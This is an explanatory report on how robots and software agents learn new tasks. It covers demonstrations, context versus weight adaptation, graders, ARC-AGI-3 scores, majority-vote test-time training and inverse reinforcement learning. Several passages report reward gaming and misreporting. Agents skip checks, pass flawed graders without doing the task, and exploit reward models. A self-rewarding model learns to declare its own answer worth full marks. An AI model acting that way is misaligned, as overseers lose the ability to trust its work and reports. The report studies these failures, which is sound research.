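When the scene departed from the training conditions in this way, the instruction-following policy lost up to three times as much performance at L5 as the policy with the video. Some of this robustness comes from the fresh demonstration, since a person can record a video that suits the changed scene. Skild AI also varied how much the scene differed from the video while keeping the training conditions the same. The policy with the video still worked with other positions and objects, and its performance dropped sharply only at L5. In the warehouse, a new carton position would probably not require a new video, but moving the carton to the robot's other side might.

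### From single steps to whole tasks

The 66% is a success rate per step. Whenever the robot failed at a step, a person corrected the failure so that the test could continue. This is a sensible way to measure every step of a long task, but it doesn't show how often the robot would finish the whole task alone.

Suppose a task has n steps and the robot completes each with probability p. A person then has to step in n(1 − p) times on average. If the steps are independent, the robot finishes the task unaided with probability pⁿ. For a task with 30 steps:

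| Success per step | Average interventions | Unaided completion |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | 10.2 | 4 in a million |
| 86% | 4.2 | 1% |
| 99% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99.65% | 0.1 | 90% |

The last row comes from solving p³⁰ = 0.9, which gives p = 0.9^(1/30) ≈ 0.9965. At 66%, the robot fails about one step in three. To finish nine tasks in ten alone, it could fail only about one step in 285, roughly 100 times less often. Even with the 2,000 training episodes, it would fall far short of that rate.

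Ten interventions of 30 seconds each would take five minutes of a person's time, half the length of a ten-minute task, and someone would also have to watch for failures. At that rate, operating the robot would soon take more human time than was saved by teaching it with a single video.

The average number of interventions doesn't depend on whether the steps are independent, but the chance of finishing without help does. Suppose the robot completes 99% of the steps in one 30-step task and 33% in another. The average is still 66%, but the robot finishes the first task without help 74% of the time. S1's success rate presumably varies in a similar way. Skild AI shows the robot carrying out tasks with dozens of steps, and such runs would be nearly impossible to film if every step had a 66% chance of success.

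If the robot can make six independent attempts at each step, a 66% chance of success per attempt becomes 99.8% per step and 95% for the whole task. S1 often tries again after a failure, but the 66% may already include some of those second attempts. The attempts are also not fully independent, because a robot that has misjudged a grip will often misjudge it again. Some mistakes, such as breaking an egg, rule out a second attempt.

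### How new the tasks are, and who did the work before

A model that has seen thousands of people pour water may need little further instruction to pour coffee, so apparent learning from one example could be recognition of a familiar task. Generalist did not design its training data to include its ten test tasks, but it chose the tasks without considering what the data contained. Jars and zips are common in homes, so the model had probably seen similar movements. The weights also changed very little during fine-tuning, which suggests that the tasks were already familiar.

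Skild AI makes a stronger claim and has checked at least part of it. Its chief executive, Deepak Pathak, said that after the robot flipped a pancake, the company searched millions of hours of data for any kind of flipping and found none (Wessling, 2026, *Skild AI unveils S1 flagship robot foundation model*). If the search was thorough, the flip was new to the model, though handling a spatula may not have been. Outsiders can't repeat the search because the data are private.

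The method can be useful even when a task isn't entirely new. If the model can already grip a bag and close a carton, and one video is enough to show the order of steps a customer wants, the warehouse saves the same number of demonstrations whether this counts as learning or recombination. The distinction matters when predicting which other tasks will work. Success with jars and coffee is weak evidence that the robot can insert a fine cable into a connector.

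Some of the work people save by not recording demonstrations for each task may instead go into collecting pretraining data. GEN-1 trained on more than half a million hours of recordings from devices that people wore while they did other things, which is more than 250 years of one person's time at 2,000 working hours a year. Some of those people may have been doing jobs they would have done anyway, in which case the extra work was mainly wearing the device. The data also has to be checked, and Skild AI spends three dollars on quality control for every dollar it spends on collection.

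As with *HOST*, the pretraining hours count only when comparing with a robot trained from scratch, because the policy that needed 380 episodes had trained on the same 100,000 hours. If one video saved 32 hours of recording per task, the savings would equal those 100,000 hours after about 3,100 tasks, not counting any quality control.

It is also uncertain how much pretraining adds when examples are plentiful. Skild AI cites *FACTR 2* (Oh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) for the finding that a policy trained from scratch can match the best performance of a fine-tuned foundation model if the new dataset is large and varied enough. The paper is mainly about estimating contact forces without force sensors, and it covers five difficult tasks with 250 demonstrations each. Pathak co-wrote it, so it is not independent evidence for Skild AI's argument that the main purpose of pretraining is to make in-context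 learning possible.

Larger tests favour pretraining for ordinary fine-tuning too. In *Data from: A careful examination of large behavior models for multitask dexterous manipulation*, the Toyota Research Institute compared policies pretrained on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations with policies trained on single tasks. The trials were blind and randomised, with 1,800 runs on real robots and more than 47,000 in simulation. Pretraining made the policies more successful and more robust. Both findings could be right, because pretraining may help most when demonstrations are few, as in the GEN-1 tests, and its advantage may shrink as people record more. If so, pretraining would do more to reduce the number of demonstrations people have to record than to raise the best performance a robot can reach.

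The companies disagree about how many demonstrations there are to save. Skild AI says a robust policy for a moderately complex task needs tens to hundreds of hours of data from the place where the robot will work. Generalist reported 99% success with one hour of data. The companies may mean different things by a moderately complex task, and each has a commercial reason for its view. Skild AI sells a model that needs no fine-tuning, while the strength of Generalist's GEN-1 was needing little.

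### New robots without any demonstration

In October 2026, the start-up Dream Labs released Dream-1, a model for robots with two arms and simple grippers. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) describes it as able to follow an instruction in words to do a task without a demonstration, on robots it wasn't trained on. Customers connect their robot's cameras and controls over the internet and pay from $3 an hour.

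Dream-1 is a *world action model*, which predicts how the scene will look next together with the actions that would cause the change, so it can learn about physical movement from video. Its predecessor, described in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026), adapted to a new robot with about 30 minutes of data and could then do tasks that weren't in those data. Using 10 to 20 minutes of video from people or other robots, without motor commands, also improved its performance on unseen tasks by more than 40%.

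Dream-1 avoids much of the matching between old and new controls because it outputs only where each gripper should go and whether to open or close it, and other software turns this into joint movements. The same design causes some of its failures. 吕 (2026) explains in *机器人行业“鸡生蛋”难题，被前英伟达团队撕开一道口子*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, that the model doesn't plan the path of the whole arm. It can therefore fail when an obstacle is in the way or a joint reaches its limit.

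According to the same article, Dream-1 averaged 59% in the company's published evaluation, at roughly a sixteenth of the cost per attempt of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. This is an average task score, not the share of tasks completed, so it can't be compared with GEN-1.5's 59%. Dream Labs also shows clips from 27 unfamiliar simulated robots, many real ones and 12 partner sites. The company selected the simulated runs, so they show that the model can control these robots but not how reliably. When Dream-1 isn't good enough at a task, customers can send in a few demonstrations and have the company fine-tune it, so people still have to supply examples for those tasks.

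### Tests by outsiders

Generalist, Skild AI and Dream Labs all chose their own tasks and ran their own tests. A company can easily choose tasks that suit its model without meaning to, though the results may still be right. According to *Robocurve*, Y Combinator's profile of a start-up that builds independent robot tests, nobody really knows how good anyone else's robots are, because each laboratory evaluates its own. Robocurve is one of the 12 partner sites that tried Dream-1, but a clip from a partner site is not a benchmark result.

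Independent testing has since become more common, mostly for general language models. Anthropic distinguishes four ways such a model can control a robot. It can choose each force or movement directly, write a program that does so, give commands to a pretrained robot policy, or supervise the training of a new policy and possibly write its reward. In each case, a person can state the task in words. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduces a test in which a language model controls a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. The model practises each task five times, keeps only the notes and code it has written, and then works in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting.

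Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from many robot benchmarks. Two language models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, account for much of the recent progress, and language models now rank first and second, ahead of every model built specially for robots. Playground has followed five of the benchmarks since January 2025. The best system succeeded at least 80% of the time on 17% of their tasks in August 2025, a quarter in August 2026, and 43% by November 2026. Most tasks on real robots remain unsolved, and at an 80% success rate, a robot at a busy packing station would still fail every few minutes.

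Jobs from real workplaces are harder still. The Robots' Last Exam test, which opened to the public on November 28, 2026, began with ten jobs from settings such as tea shops, cafés and shop tills. Sina Tech's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored zero on the physical part of the test.

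## Letting a software agent learn from its own attempts

A software agent can often practise on a copy of its environment that a program restores in seconds, so it can fail many times without the manual resets that a real robot needs. Suppose the warehouse uses an agent to enter suppliers' invoices into an accounting program. The agent first has to find out which menu holds the list of suppliers and which date format the program accepts, and it has to do so again for every invoice unless it keeps what it learned. If it can learn from its attempts, nobody has to write it a manual or record examples.

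### Two places to keep experience

An agent gets feedback after each attempt, and its software can store information for the next task. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compares storing it in the context, as in in-context learning, with storing it in the weights, as in test-time training.

Experience in the context is available for the next task, and an operator can delete it if it is wrong. But the context has limited space, and the model has to process the experience again each time. Experience in the weights takes up no space in the context, but training requires computing, and an update that helps with one task can make the agent worse at others.

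DeepMind's AdA (2023) was an early agent that adapted within its context. It trained on a huge variety of simulated 3D tasks, with a memory that carried over between attempts. It could then work out unfamiliar tasks about as quickly as people, without changing its weights. LocoFormer later did much the same for walking robots. Large language models can also adapt this way to some extent without this kind of training, because they can read a record of earlier attempts.

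### Comparing context and weights on the same tasks

Mirtaheri and colleagues, most of them at Apple, tested both options with Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small language model. They took 109 tasks from four environments:

- 22 reported problems in xarray, a Python software library
- 21 jobs for an assistant that manages files and uses other apps
- 22 measurements of temperatures or melting points in a simulated laboratory
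- 44 faulty queries to repair for one financial database.

The agent works through the tasks of one environment in a random order. The researchers used five such orders in each environment, and these were the same for every method. The agent makes 16 separate attempts at a task, and only these count towards its score. It then learns from them, makes at least 16 more attempts for practice, learns again and moves on to the next task. Because the scored attempts come before any learning on that task, the score measures how much earlier tasks helped.

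To use the context, the software puts complete records of past attempts before the new task, including the actions, the environment's responses and the final feedback. There is room for about 76,000 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The software either keeps the best attempt from every round, even if it failed, or keeps only successes. When the space is full, it either drops the oldest records or stops adding new ones. The researchers tested these four combinations alone and with each of two training methods. They also tested each training method alone, for a total of 14 ways of adapting.

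One training method was *GRPO*, short for group relative policy optimisation. It is a form of reinforcement learning that compares attempts at the same task. If attempt i gets reward rᵢ, its *advantage* is

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r₁₆)/16.

If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. Training makes the tokens in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less probable. If ρ is a token's new probability divided by its old one, training tries to increase

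min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.28) × A),

where "clip" keeps ρ between 0.8 and 1.28. A token from a successful attempt therefore brings no further benefit once it has become 28% more probable, which stops one lucky attempt from changing the model too much.

An agent trained with GRPO learns nothing from a round in which all 16 attempts get the same reward. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time will have a mix of successes and failures in about 81% of rounds, but one that succeeds 1% of the time will have a mix in only 15%. The method therefore suits tasks that the agent can already do occasionally.

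The other method was *self-distillation*, in a version called SDPO. The teacher is a slowly updated copy of the same model with extra information in its context. This is a successful attempt from the same round or, if there is none, the feedback on the student's failure. The teacher goes through the student's attempt and gives its own probabilities for each next token. Training then reduces

Σₐ π_student(a) log(π_student(a)/π_teacher(a)),

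where a stands for the possible next tokens. The student gets a correction for every token instead of one number per attempt, and it can learn even when every attempt fails.

The table gives success rates in per cent. The three methods with context kept only successes and stopped adding records when the space was full.

| Method | Code | Apps | Laboratory | Database | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
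| No adaptation | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| Self-distillation | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| GRPO | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Context | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Context and self-distillation | 35.2 | 76.8 | 50.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
| Context and GRPO | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

Keeping past successes in the context raised the average by 20.6 points, and adding GRPO raised it by another 2.2. The smaller gain is less certain because the two averages have standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 points. GRPO helped most when the context also contained failures and the software stopped adding records once the space was full. In that setup, it raised the average from 43.5% to 49.8% and improved results in all 20 combinations of environment and task order. But leaving the failures out of the context gave 49.4% without any training, so GRPO may have partly made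 up for badly chosen records.

In the database environment, which had about twice as many tasks as the others, GRPO alone did slightly better than context alone, so training may matter more over long periods, when most past attempts no longer fit in the context. GRPO and self-distillation were not compared on quite equal terms, since GRPO made 32 attempts and eight training steps per task, and self-distillation made 48 attempts and three steps. All the results come from one small model. Mirtaheri and colleagues cite another comparison in which changing the weights worked better than using the context on an adversarial instruction-following task.

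### Why agents with experience skip checks

With past attempts in its context, the agent didn't have to look up the same things again. In the app environment, it almost stopped consulting the documentation, and its success rate rose. But it also began to skip steps that every new task needs.

In the database environment, the agent can run a repaired query before submitting it. Agents with records of past attempts in their context increasingly submitted without running anything. On the last task of one run, all 16 attempts without adaptation ran a query first, while none of the 16 with records did. A plausible reason is that each record contains both table names, which stay the same from task to task, and a final query, which was right only for the old task. A model that continues the pattern may assume both still apply.

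An app task shows how GRPO can help. The agent had to split a $119 electricity bill between four people and request payment from the other three. In one attempt, an agent with past records asked each for $31.25 and submitted. With GRPO added, an agent worked out the correct $29.75 and read back all three requests before submitting. All 16 attempts with GRPO succeeded, compared with 10 of 16 with context alone.

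If attempts that include a check succeed more often, they have a positive advantage, and GRPO makes checking more likely. In the database environment, agents trained with GRPO went back to running queries, regardless of which records the software kept. They still skipped most of the lookups that past attempts had made unnecessary.

Self-distillation didn't restore checking as reliably, possibly because a teacher that has just read a successful attempt has little need to look anything up. If the student runs a query half the time and the teacher would do so 10% of the time, training pushes the student towards 10%, even though the student won't have the solution when it works alone. This explanation is still a hypothesis, as is the idea that the extra checks caused GRPO's gains. Testing either would require forcing agents to check or preventing them from checking.

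### The people behind the graders

No person had to label attempts during these runs, but all 14 methods relied on graders that people had written for existing benchmarks. The graders used software tests, lists of requirements for the app tasks, subgoals for the laboratory and test cases for the database. Even the methods that did not update the weights needed a grader to decide which attempts to keep. At 32 attempts per task, one pass through the 109 tasks produces 3,488 attempts to grade, which would take a person about 116 hours at two minutes each.

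Some of the verdicts were questionable. In one database task, the agent had to count the loans in two categories, and the grader rejected correct counts because of the order of the rows, which the instruction didn't specify. In the laboratory, one attempt to measure the melting point of chocolate passed even though the agent never heated the chocolate, because its reading of 10°C happened to point to the right answer box. An agent that trains on such verdicts can learn the wrong procedure.

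For the invoices, somebody would have to write a program that checks whether an entry is correct. They would also have to set up a copy of the accounting system, where 32 attempts at the same payment do no harm. This work replaces a large number of recorded examples, but it may take an engineer days.

### Getting unstuck

Experience can also keep an agent repeating something that used to work. In a text adventure, for example, an agent may open the first door in every attempt and never get any further, because its memory contains records of that action scoring points. *Actions Should Earn Their Credit* (Sun, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with EARN, a method that does not change the model's weights.

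EARN keeps track of the score that the agent has repeatedly reached, called the *frontier*. Actions that lead to a score above the frontier get high credit, and actions that only lead to a familiar score get less. The language model proposes actions with probabilities p₀(a), and EARN adjusts them to

p(a) ∝ p₀(a) × exp(βÂ(a)),

where Â(a) is the action's credit compared with the other options and β sets how much credit matters. Suppose the model gives a 60% probability to opening the door and 40% to searching the cellar, β is 1, and the relative credits are −1 and +1. The two options then have weights of 0.6 × 0.37 = 0.22 and 0.4 × 2.72 = 1.09, so the agent searches the cellar with a probability of 83%.

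In the last four attempts, the agent stops exploring and replays a good route from its memory for as long as the situation matches the recording. Sun and colleagues compared EARN with five other ways of reusing experience with the same frozen model, Gemma-4-31B, in text adventures, laboratory tasks and a survival game. EARN had the best or tied for best average score over the last four attempts in 31 of 33 combinations of task and practice time. In the adventure game Zork I, with 50 attempts of 50 steps each, it scored 54.0, compared with 47.5 for the next best method.

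That measure suits the method, because the replay starts in exactly the attempts that count. In a test on another game, removing the replay lowered the score from 20.8 to 12.0, and so did removing the credits based on the frontier. Replay makes sense for an accounting program that works the same way every day, though each invoice still needs its own figures. In the laboratory tasks, where objects or materials changed between attempts, EARN still did well because it could fall back on the credits. More practice didn't always help there. On one electrical conductivity task, the score fell from 87.3 after ten attempts to 75.0 after thirty.

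An agent can also get stuck within a single attempt, for instance by searching the same three cupboards over and over. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *No Time Like the Present*, try to prevent this with *agentic test-time training*, which updates the model's weights during the attempt. Every five steps, the model trains to predict a recent piece of text, which may be its own reasoning, the environment's response or a summary of its progress. This requires no grader or human labels.

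The danger is that a stuck agent writes the same thing again, trains on it and becomes even more likely to repeat it. Wang and colleagues therefore give repeated phrases less influence on the training. A token's weight is

w = max(w_min, 1/(1 + f)),

where f is how often the phrase around it appeared in earlier updates and w_min is a lower limit. A phrase that has appeared three times counts for a quarter as much as a new one, unless the limit is higher.

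On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, training on the model's own text in this way raised the success rate of Qwen3.5-9B from 50.7% to 55.7%. Without the rule for repeated phrases, the rate was 53.1%. The standard errors are one or two points, so it is uncertain how much the rule contributed. A smaller model that could hardly do the tasks rose only from 1.9% to 3.6%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the method mostly preserves abilities the model already has. The method takes 1.9 times as long. The software also discards the changes after each attempt, so the agent would start the next invoice with no memory of the last one.

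### Measuring what an agent gains from experience

A high success rate doesn't prove that an agent has learned anything, because a strong model may have been able to do the tasks from the start. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, measure learning by running each system twice, once with its memory and once without. The *normalised gain* is

(r_with − r_without)/(r_max − r_without),

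where r_with and r_without are the average rewards and r_max is the highest possible one. A system that scores 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it has a gain of 0.15/0.60 = 25%.

The benchmark, CL-Bench, has six sequences of related tasks, from software engineering to poker. In one, the agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews. The tables have obscure names, and prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores more for using fewer. Halfway through, some of the tables get new names, so part of what the agent has learned becomes false. Two or three experts reviewed each sequence to check that it was realistic and that experience would help. Each expert spent about two hours per round.

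The highest gain was 25.4%, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the context. The same model gained 18.2% when it kept its own notes instead. ACE, a system that maintains a playbook of lessons, gained 8.6% with GPT-5.4 and cost $62.80 per run, about twice as much as the best system. Asawa and colleagues conclude that a plain history works better than specialised memory. However, one memory system, Mem0, gained 20.2% with GPT-5.4, practically the same as the 20.1% for plain history.

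Many failures came from beliefs the agent formed early and kept despite contrary feedback. Specialised memory can make this worse by storing a hasty generalisation without the observations behind it. The models in the test date from early 2026, so current ones may do better. The test also favours plain history because its sequences contain only tens of tasks. An agent that has worked for months will have far more records than fit in its context.

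### Games without instructions

The agents described so far knew their task. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces a benchmark of small games in which an agent must discover the goal as well as the rules. Each game appears as a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The agent can press a few keys or click on a cell, and is told in the prompt only that it is playing a game and should try to win. Later levels combine the rules of earlier ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed.

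If a typical successful person takes h actions to finish a level and the agent takes a actions, the agent scores about (h/a)². Taking twice as many actions as the person gives 25%, and ten times as many gives 1%. When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5%. Because the ratio is squared, a model can score that low even if it finishes some levels.

By November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. With the standard setup, it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup, as Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

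The two setups differ in what the agent can remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains how the company noticed the memory problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard setup threw away the model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. The model could still see its recent moves and brief notes, but it had to work out much of the game again each turn.

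OpenAI turned on two settings. One keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, *compaction*, summarises a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out such provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. ARC Prize later began publishing both kinds of result. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, best scores of 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with the adapted one.

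The adaptation therefore contains no hints about the games. OpenAI already used both settings in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, and nobody has to do anything extra for a new game. Neither company says how many hours people spent building the features, but that work was done once and serves very many tasks, so the difference between 70.3% and 100% represents almost no human work per game. It also shows how much a model's apparent ability to learn depends on software that somebody else designed. OpenAI's engineers had to read the model's attempts before they understood why it was doing so badly.

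Researchers hired by the Foundation studied three of the public games, then built *harnesses*, the software around a model, with hand-written strategies. One harness raised the score of Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but the model scored 0% on a different game with or without it. The official scores exclude such systems because the human work put into the harness helped with some games and not others.

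Human work may also enter through the training data. A developer can use a program to generate thousands of similar games, then train a model on them. The Foundation suspects that something like this happened with its older puzzles, because Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' colour numbering in its reasoning although the prompt didn't contain it. The Foundation designed the private ARC-AGI-3 games to differ from the public ones so that this would be harder to do.

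With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels. It invented a shorthand for its notes, which recorded where objects were, what each control did and what it planned to do. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote small programs for particular games, such as a route finder for a maze. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games if that total covers one pass. A human tester cost less than $18 per game.

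Not every current model can learn this way. ARC Prize lists scores of 97% or more for the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but 2.82% for Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, an older test with fixed puzzles, but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. The games are also much more orderly than most workplaces, because the same action always has the same effect and each level has a definite end.

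### Choosing context, weights or both

In a new environment, it makes sense to start by putting full records of successful attempts in the agent's context, which requires no training. The records need summarizing only when they no longer fit. Each environment should probably have its own records. When Mirtaheri and colleagues gave agents records from a different environment, success rose on the coding tasks but fell on the app tasks. Old records can also mislead an agent after an unannounced change, but deleting them is easier than reversing training's changes to the weights.

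The software around the agent might prevent skipped checks by rejecting a database query that the agent hasn't run, or an invoice that it hasn't read back. An engineer could write such a rule quickly, but none of these studies tested one.

Training the agent's weights makes more sense when an environment has many similar tasks, a program can grade the attempts, and the agent succeeds at some tasks but not all. It requires access to the weights, which the developers of many commercial models don't provide. Without a grader, agentic test-time training can help a little, and some methods use a majority vote among the agent's own answers as the reward.

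An agent that trains with records in its context should usually keep them afterwards. Mirtaheri and colleagues retested one such agent on coding tasks it had already practised. It succeeded 43.8% of the time with its new weights and its records, 32.1% with only the weights and 23.6% with only the records.

Whether the training is worth the effort depends on how often the agent will do the work. Suppose the gains from the Apple study carried over to 1,000 invoices, and a person needed ten minutes to correct each failure. Keeping past successes in the context would prevent about 206 failures and save 34 hours. Adding GRPO would prevent another 22 and save less than four more hours. If an engineer needed a 40-hour week to set up the training, the agent would have to process about 11,000 invoices before the training saved that much time.

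## Telling the agent what counts as success in the new task

An agent can learn from practice only if something shows it which attempts succeeded. In the Apple experiments, human-written graders did this. Experience from earlier tasks can help an agent reach a goal faster, but the agent usually can't work out from that experience what a new customer wants.

Suppose one customer wants the manual on top of the product and another wants it beside the product. If the robot has no information about whose order it is packing, it will treat both alike and get one wrong, however many old orders it has learned from. Somebody has to supply that information, or must already have built something that supplies it.

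### How much a broad model can guess

A broadly pretrained model knows a lot about what people usually want, so it may need only a hint about the goal of a new task. For example, Skild AI's robot used a cup in place of the watering can in its video, so it had apparently worked out that the point was to water the plant. The best language models also win the ARC-AGI-3 games although nobody tells them the goal. But these goals were easier to infer, because most people would guess what a watering can is for, and a game confirms a correct guess by moving to the next level. When a customer has unusual wishes, the agent can't guess them from what people usually want, and it gets no such confirmation.

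Bayes' rule shows how a good guess can get in the way. Say 95% of customers want the manual beside the product and 5% want it on top. The robot sees one demonstration with the manual on top, which is ten times as likely if the customer wants it there as if the demonstrator was careless. The probability that the customer wants it on top is then

0.05 × 10 / (0.05 × 10 + 0.95) ≈ 34%,

so the robot should still put it beside the product. A second, independent demonstration raises the probability to 84%. If the robot had started with no idea of what customers want, one demonstration would have raised it to 91%. Knowing what is usual saves work for most customers but makes an unusual one harder to recognise. A written instruction to put the manual on top is much stronger evidence, since people rarely write that by accident.

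A model can also understand what someone intends and still act against it. Getting better at inferring intentions doesn't help with that, and some of the evidence below suggests that reinforcement learning can make it worse.

### What each way of stating a goal costs

| Source of the goal | Human work for a new task | Common failure |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in words | A sentence, then corrections | It leaves something out |
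| Demonstration | Minutes to hours of recording | The agent learns an accidental detail |
| Written test | Hours to days of programming | The agent passes without doing the task |
| Learned reward model | Many comparisons or ratings | It overrates unfamiliar attempts |
| Reward written by a language model | A description and a measure of success | The code inherits gaps in the description |
| The model's own majority vote | No labels | Training reinforces a common mistake |

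Instructions take little human work because the listener fills in what they leave out. The weights in successor features are an even shorter kind of instruction, but they can express only goals that the existing features cover.

A written test takes more work at first and almost none per attempt after that, but it checks only what its author thought of. For example, a scale under the carton would detect a missing manual but not a misplaced one.

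For qualities that are hard to program, such as neat packing, developers often train a *reward model*. People look at pairs of attempts and choose the better one, and a network learns scores r such that

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If attempt A scores two points more than attempt B, the model predicts that people will prefer A 88% of the time. The judgments still apply in a new task as long as people want the same things there. But training the agent is a search for attempts with high scores, and it may find some whose scores are too high, because the scores are least reliable for attempts unlike any that people compared.

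Language models can also write the reward as computer code. An early system, Eureka (2023), had GPT-4 propose reward functions, trained a simulated robot with each, and gave the results back to GPT-4 to improve the code. Its rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. DrEureka (2024) extended this to real robots by also having the language model choose the ranges for domain randomisation, which engineers had previously set by hand. Since then, general models have written rewards as part of supervising the whole training of a new policy.

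This removes much of the engineering. But Eureka needed a measure of success to choose between its candidate rewards, and a person supplied it. For neat packing, somebody would still have to define neatness or judge the results.

### Letting the model vote on its own answers

Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained a language model without any labels. In their method, *test-time reinforcement learning*, the model answers each question many times, and the most frequent answer is treated as correct. Attempts that match it get a reward of 1 and the others get 0, and GRPO then updates the weights. The researchers trained on each benchmark's questions separately before testing on that benchmark, which is legitimate because the method never uses the true answers.

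It works when the model is right more often than it makes any particular mistake. Take a question with two possible answers and 15 independent attempts, each right with probability p. The right answer wins the vote if at least eight attempts give it, which happens with probability

Σₖ₌₈¹⁵ C(15, k) pᵏ(1 − p)¹⁵⁻ᵏ,

where C(15, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of 15.

| Single attempt is right | Vote is right |
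|---|---|
| 30% | 5% |
| 40% | 21% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 79% |
| 70% | 95% |

More attempts make the majority vote more accurate if the model is right more than half the time, and less accurate if it is right less than half the time. With 101 attempts, the vote is correct about 98% of the time for a model that is right 60% of the time, and about 2% of the time for one that is right 40% of the time.

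If nine of the 15 attempts give the same wrong answer, the average reward is 0.6, so each wrong attempt has an advantage of 0.4 and each right one an advantage of −0.6. Training therefore makes the wrong answer more probable. If its probability rises from 60% to 70%, the chance that the right answer wins the next vote falls from 21% to 5%, so later rounds are likely to reinforce the error.

Voting among a model's answers tolerates lower accuracy when a question has many possible answers. A model that solves an arithmetic problem in only 40% of its attempts may make a different mistake in each of the others, and the right answer will then usually get the most votes. The vote can go wrong when many attempts make the same mistake. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that on complex problems the majority can reflect a systematic bias,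 and that the vote discards the information in the minority answers, even when one of them is right.

Several remedies use other evidence. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks answers with tools, so that a wrong answer can be rejected even when it is the most common one. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks, for each question during training, what share of the attempts agree with the leading answer and how often the leading answer has changed in recent steps. These figures need no labels and can warn of a collapse, but they don't show whether the leading answer is right, even when 90% of the attempts agree on it.

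*Learning on the Job* (2025) compares voting with training on the most relevant tasks from an existing collection. Training on the collection worked better on most benchmarks for Qwen3-8B, while voting worked better for the strongest model in the comparison. This roughly fits the arithmetic of voting, since a stronger model's majority answer is correct more often. Using the collection first and voting afterwards gave the best results on all the mathematics benchmarks, probably because the first stage made the majority answer correct on more questions. Somebody had to assemble the collection, but it can be reused for many later tasks.

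Voting is a way to find the answer to a question that already has one, but it can't be used to find out what a customer wants. If the model puts manuals beside the product by default, all 15 attempts may agree and still be wrong.

A small experiment shows that a model's approval of its own answers may have little to do with any outside goal. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) asked a small language model to rate each of its answers from 0 to 9, without giving criteria, and used the rating as the reward. All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same prompts, mostly about the model itself, but they produced models that behaved differently. Some claimed human-like feelings, one wrote strings of hyphenated words, and one learned to announce that its answer was a complete draft worth full marks. Nothing in the set-up could have detected this drift. Zhong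 calls it a toy project, and a larger model might be steadier.

### A reward inferred in one warehouse can fail in another

Demonstrations can give an agent a goal as well as movements to copy. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the search for a reward that would explain the demonstrator's behaviour. An agent could then use that reward in a new environment, where copying the old movements might fail. But many rewards explain the same behaviour, and they can favour different actions once the environment changes.

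Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from an older result on *reward shaping*. Give every state s a number Φ(s), and change the reward for moving from s to s′ to

r̂ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a whole run, the extra terms are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. When they are added up, everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), which doesn't depend on what the agent does. The best policy is the same under r̂ as under r, so no number of perfect demonstrations in that environment can distinguish the two.

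A robot pushes each parcel into one of two chutes. In the old warehouse, the left chute leads to the van and the right one to the waste bin. The true reward is 1 for a parcel in the van and 0 otherwise. Φ is also 1 for the van and 0 for everything else, including after the run ends, and γ = 1. The shaped reward is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 for pushing left and 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 when the parcel is in the van, so the robot now gets the reward for the push instead of the result.

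Suppose a new warehouse has the chutes the other way round, and the agent has stored the reward it inferred as a number for each action in each state.

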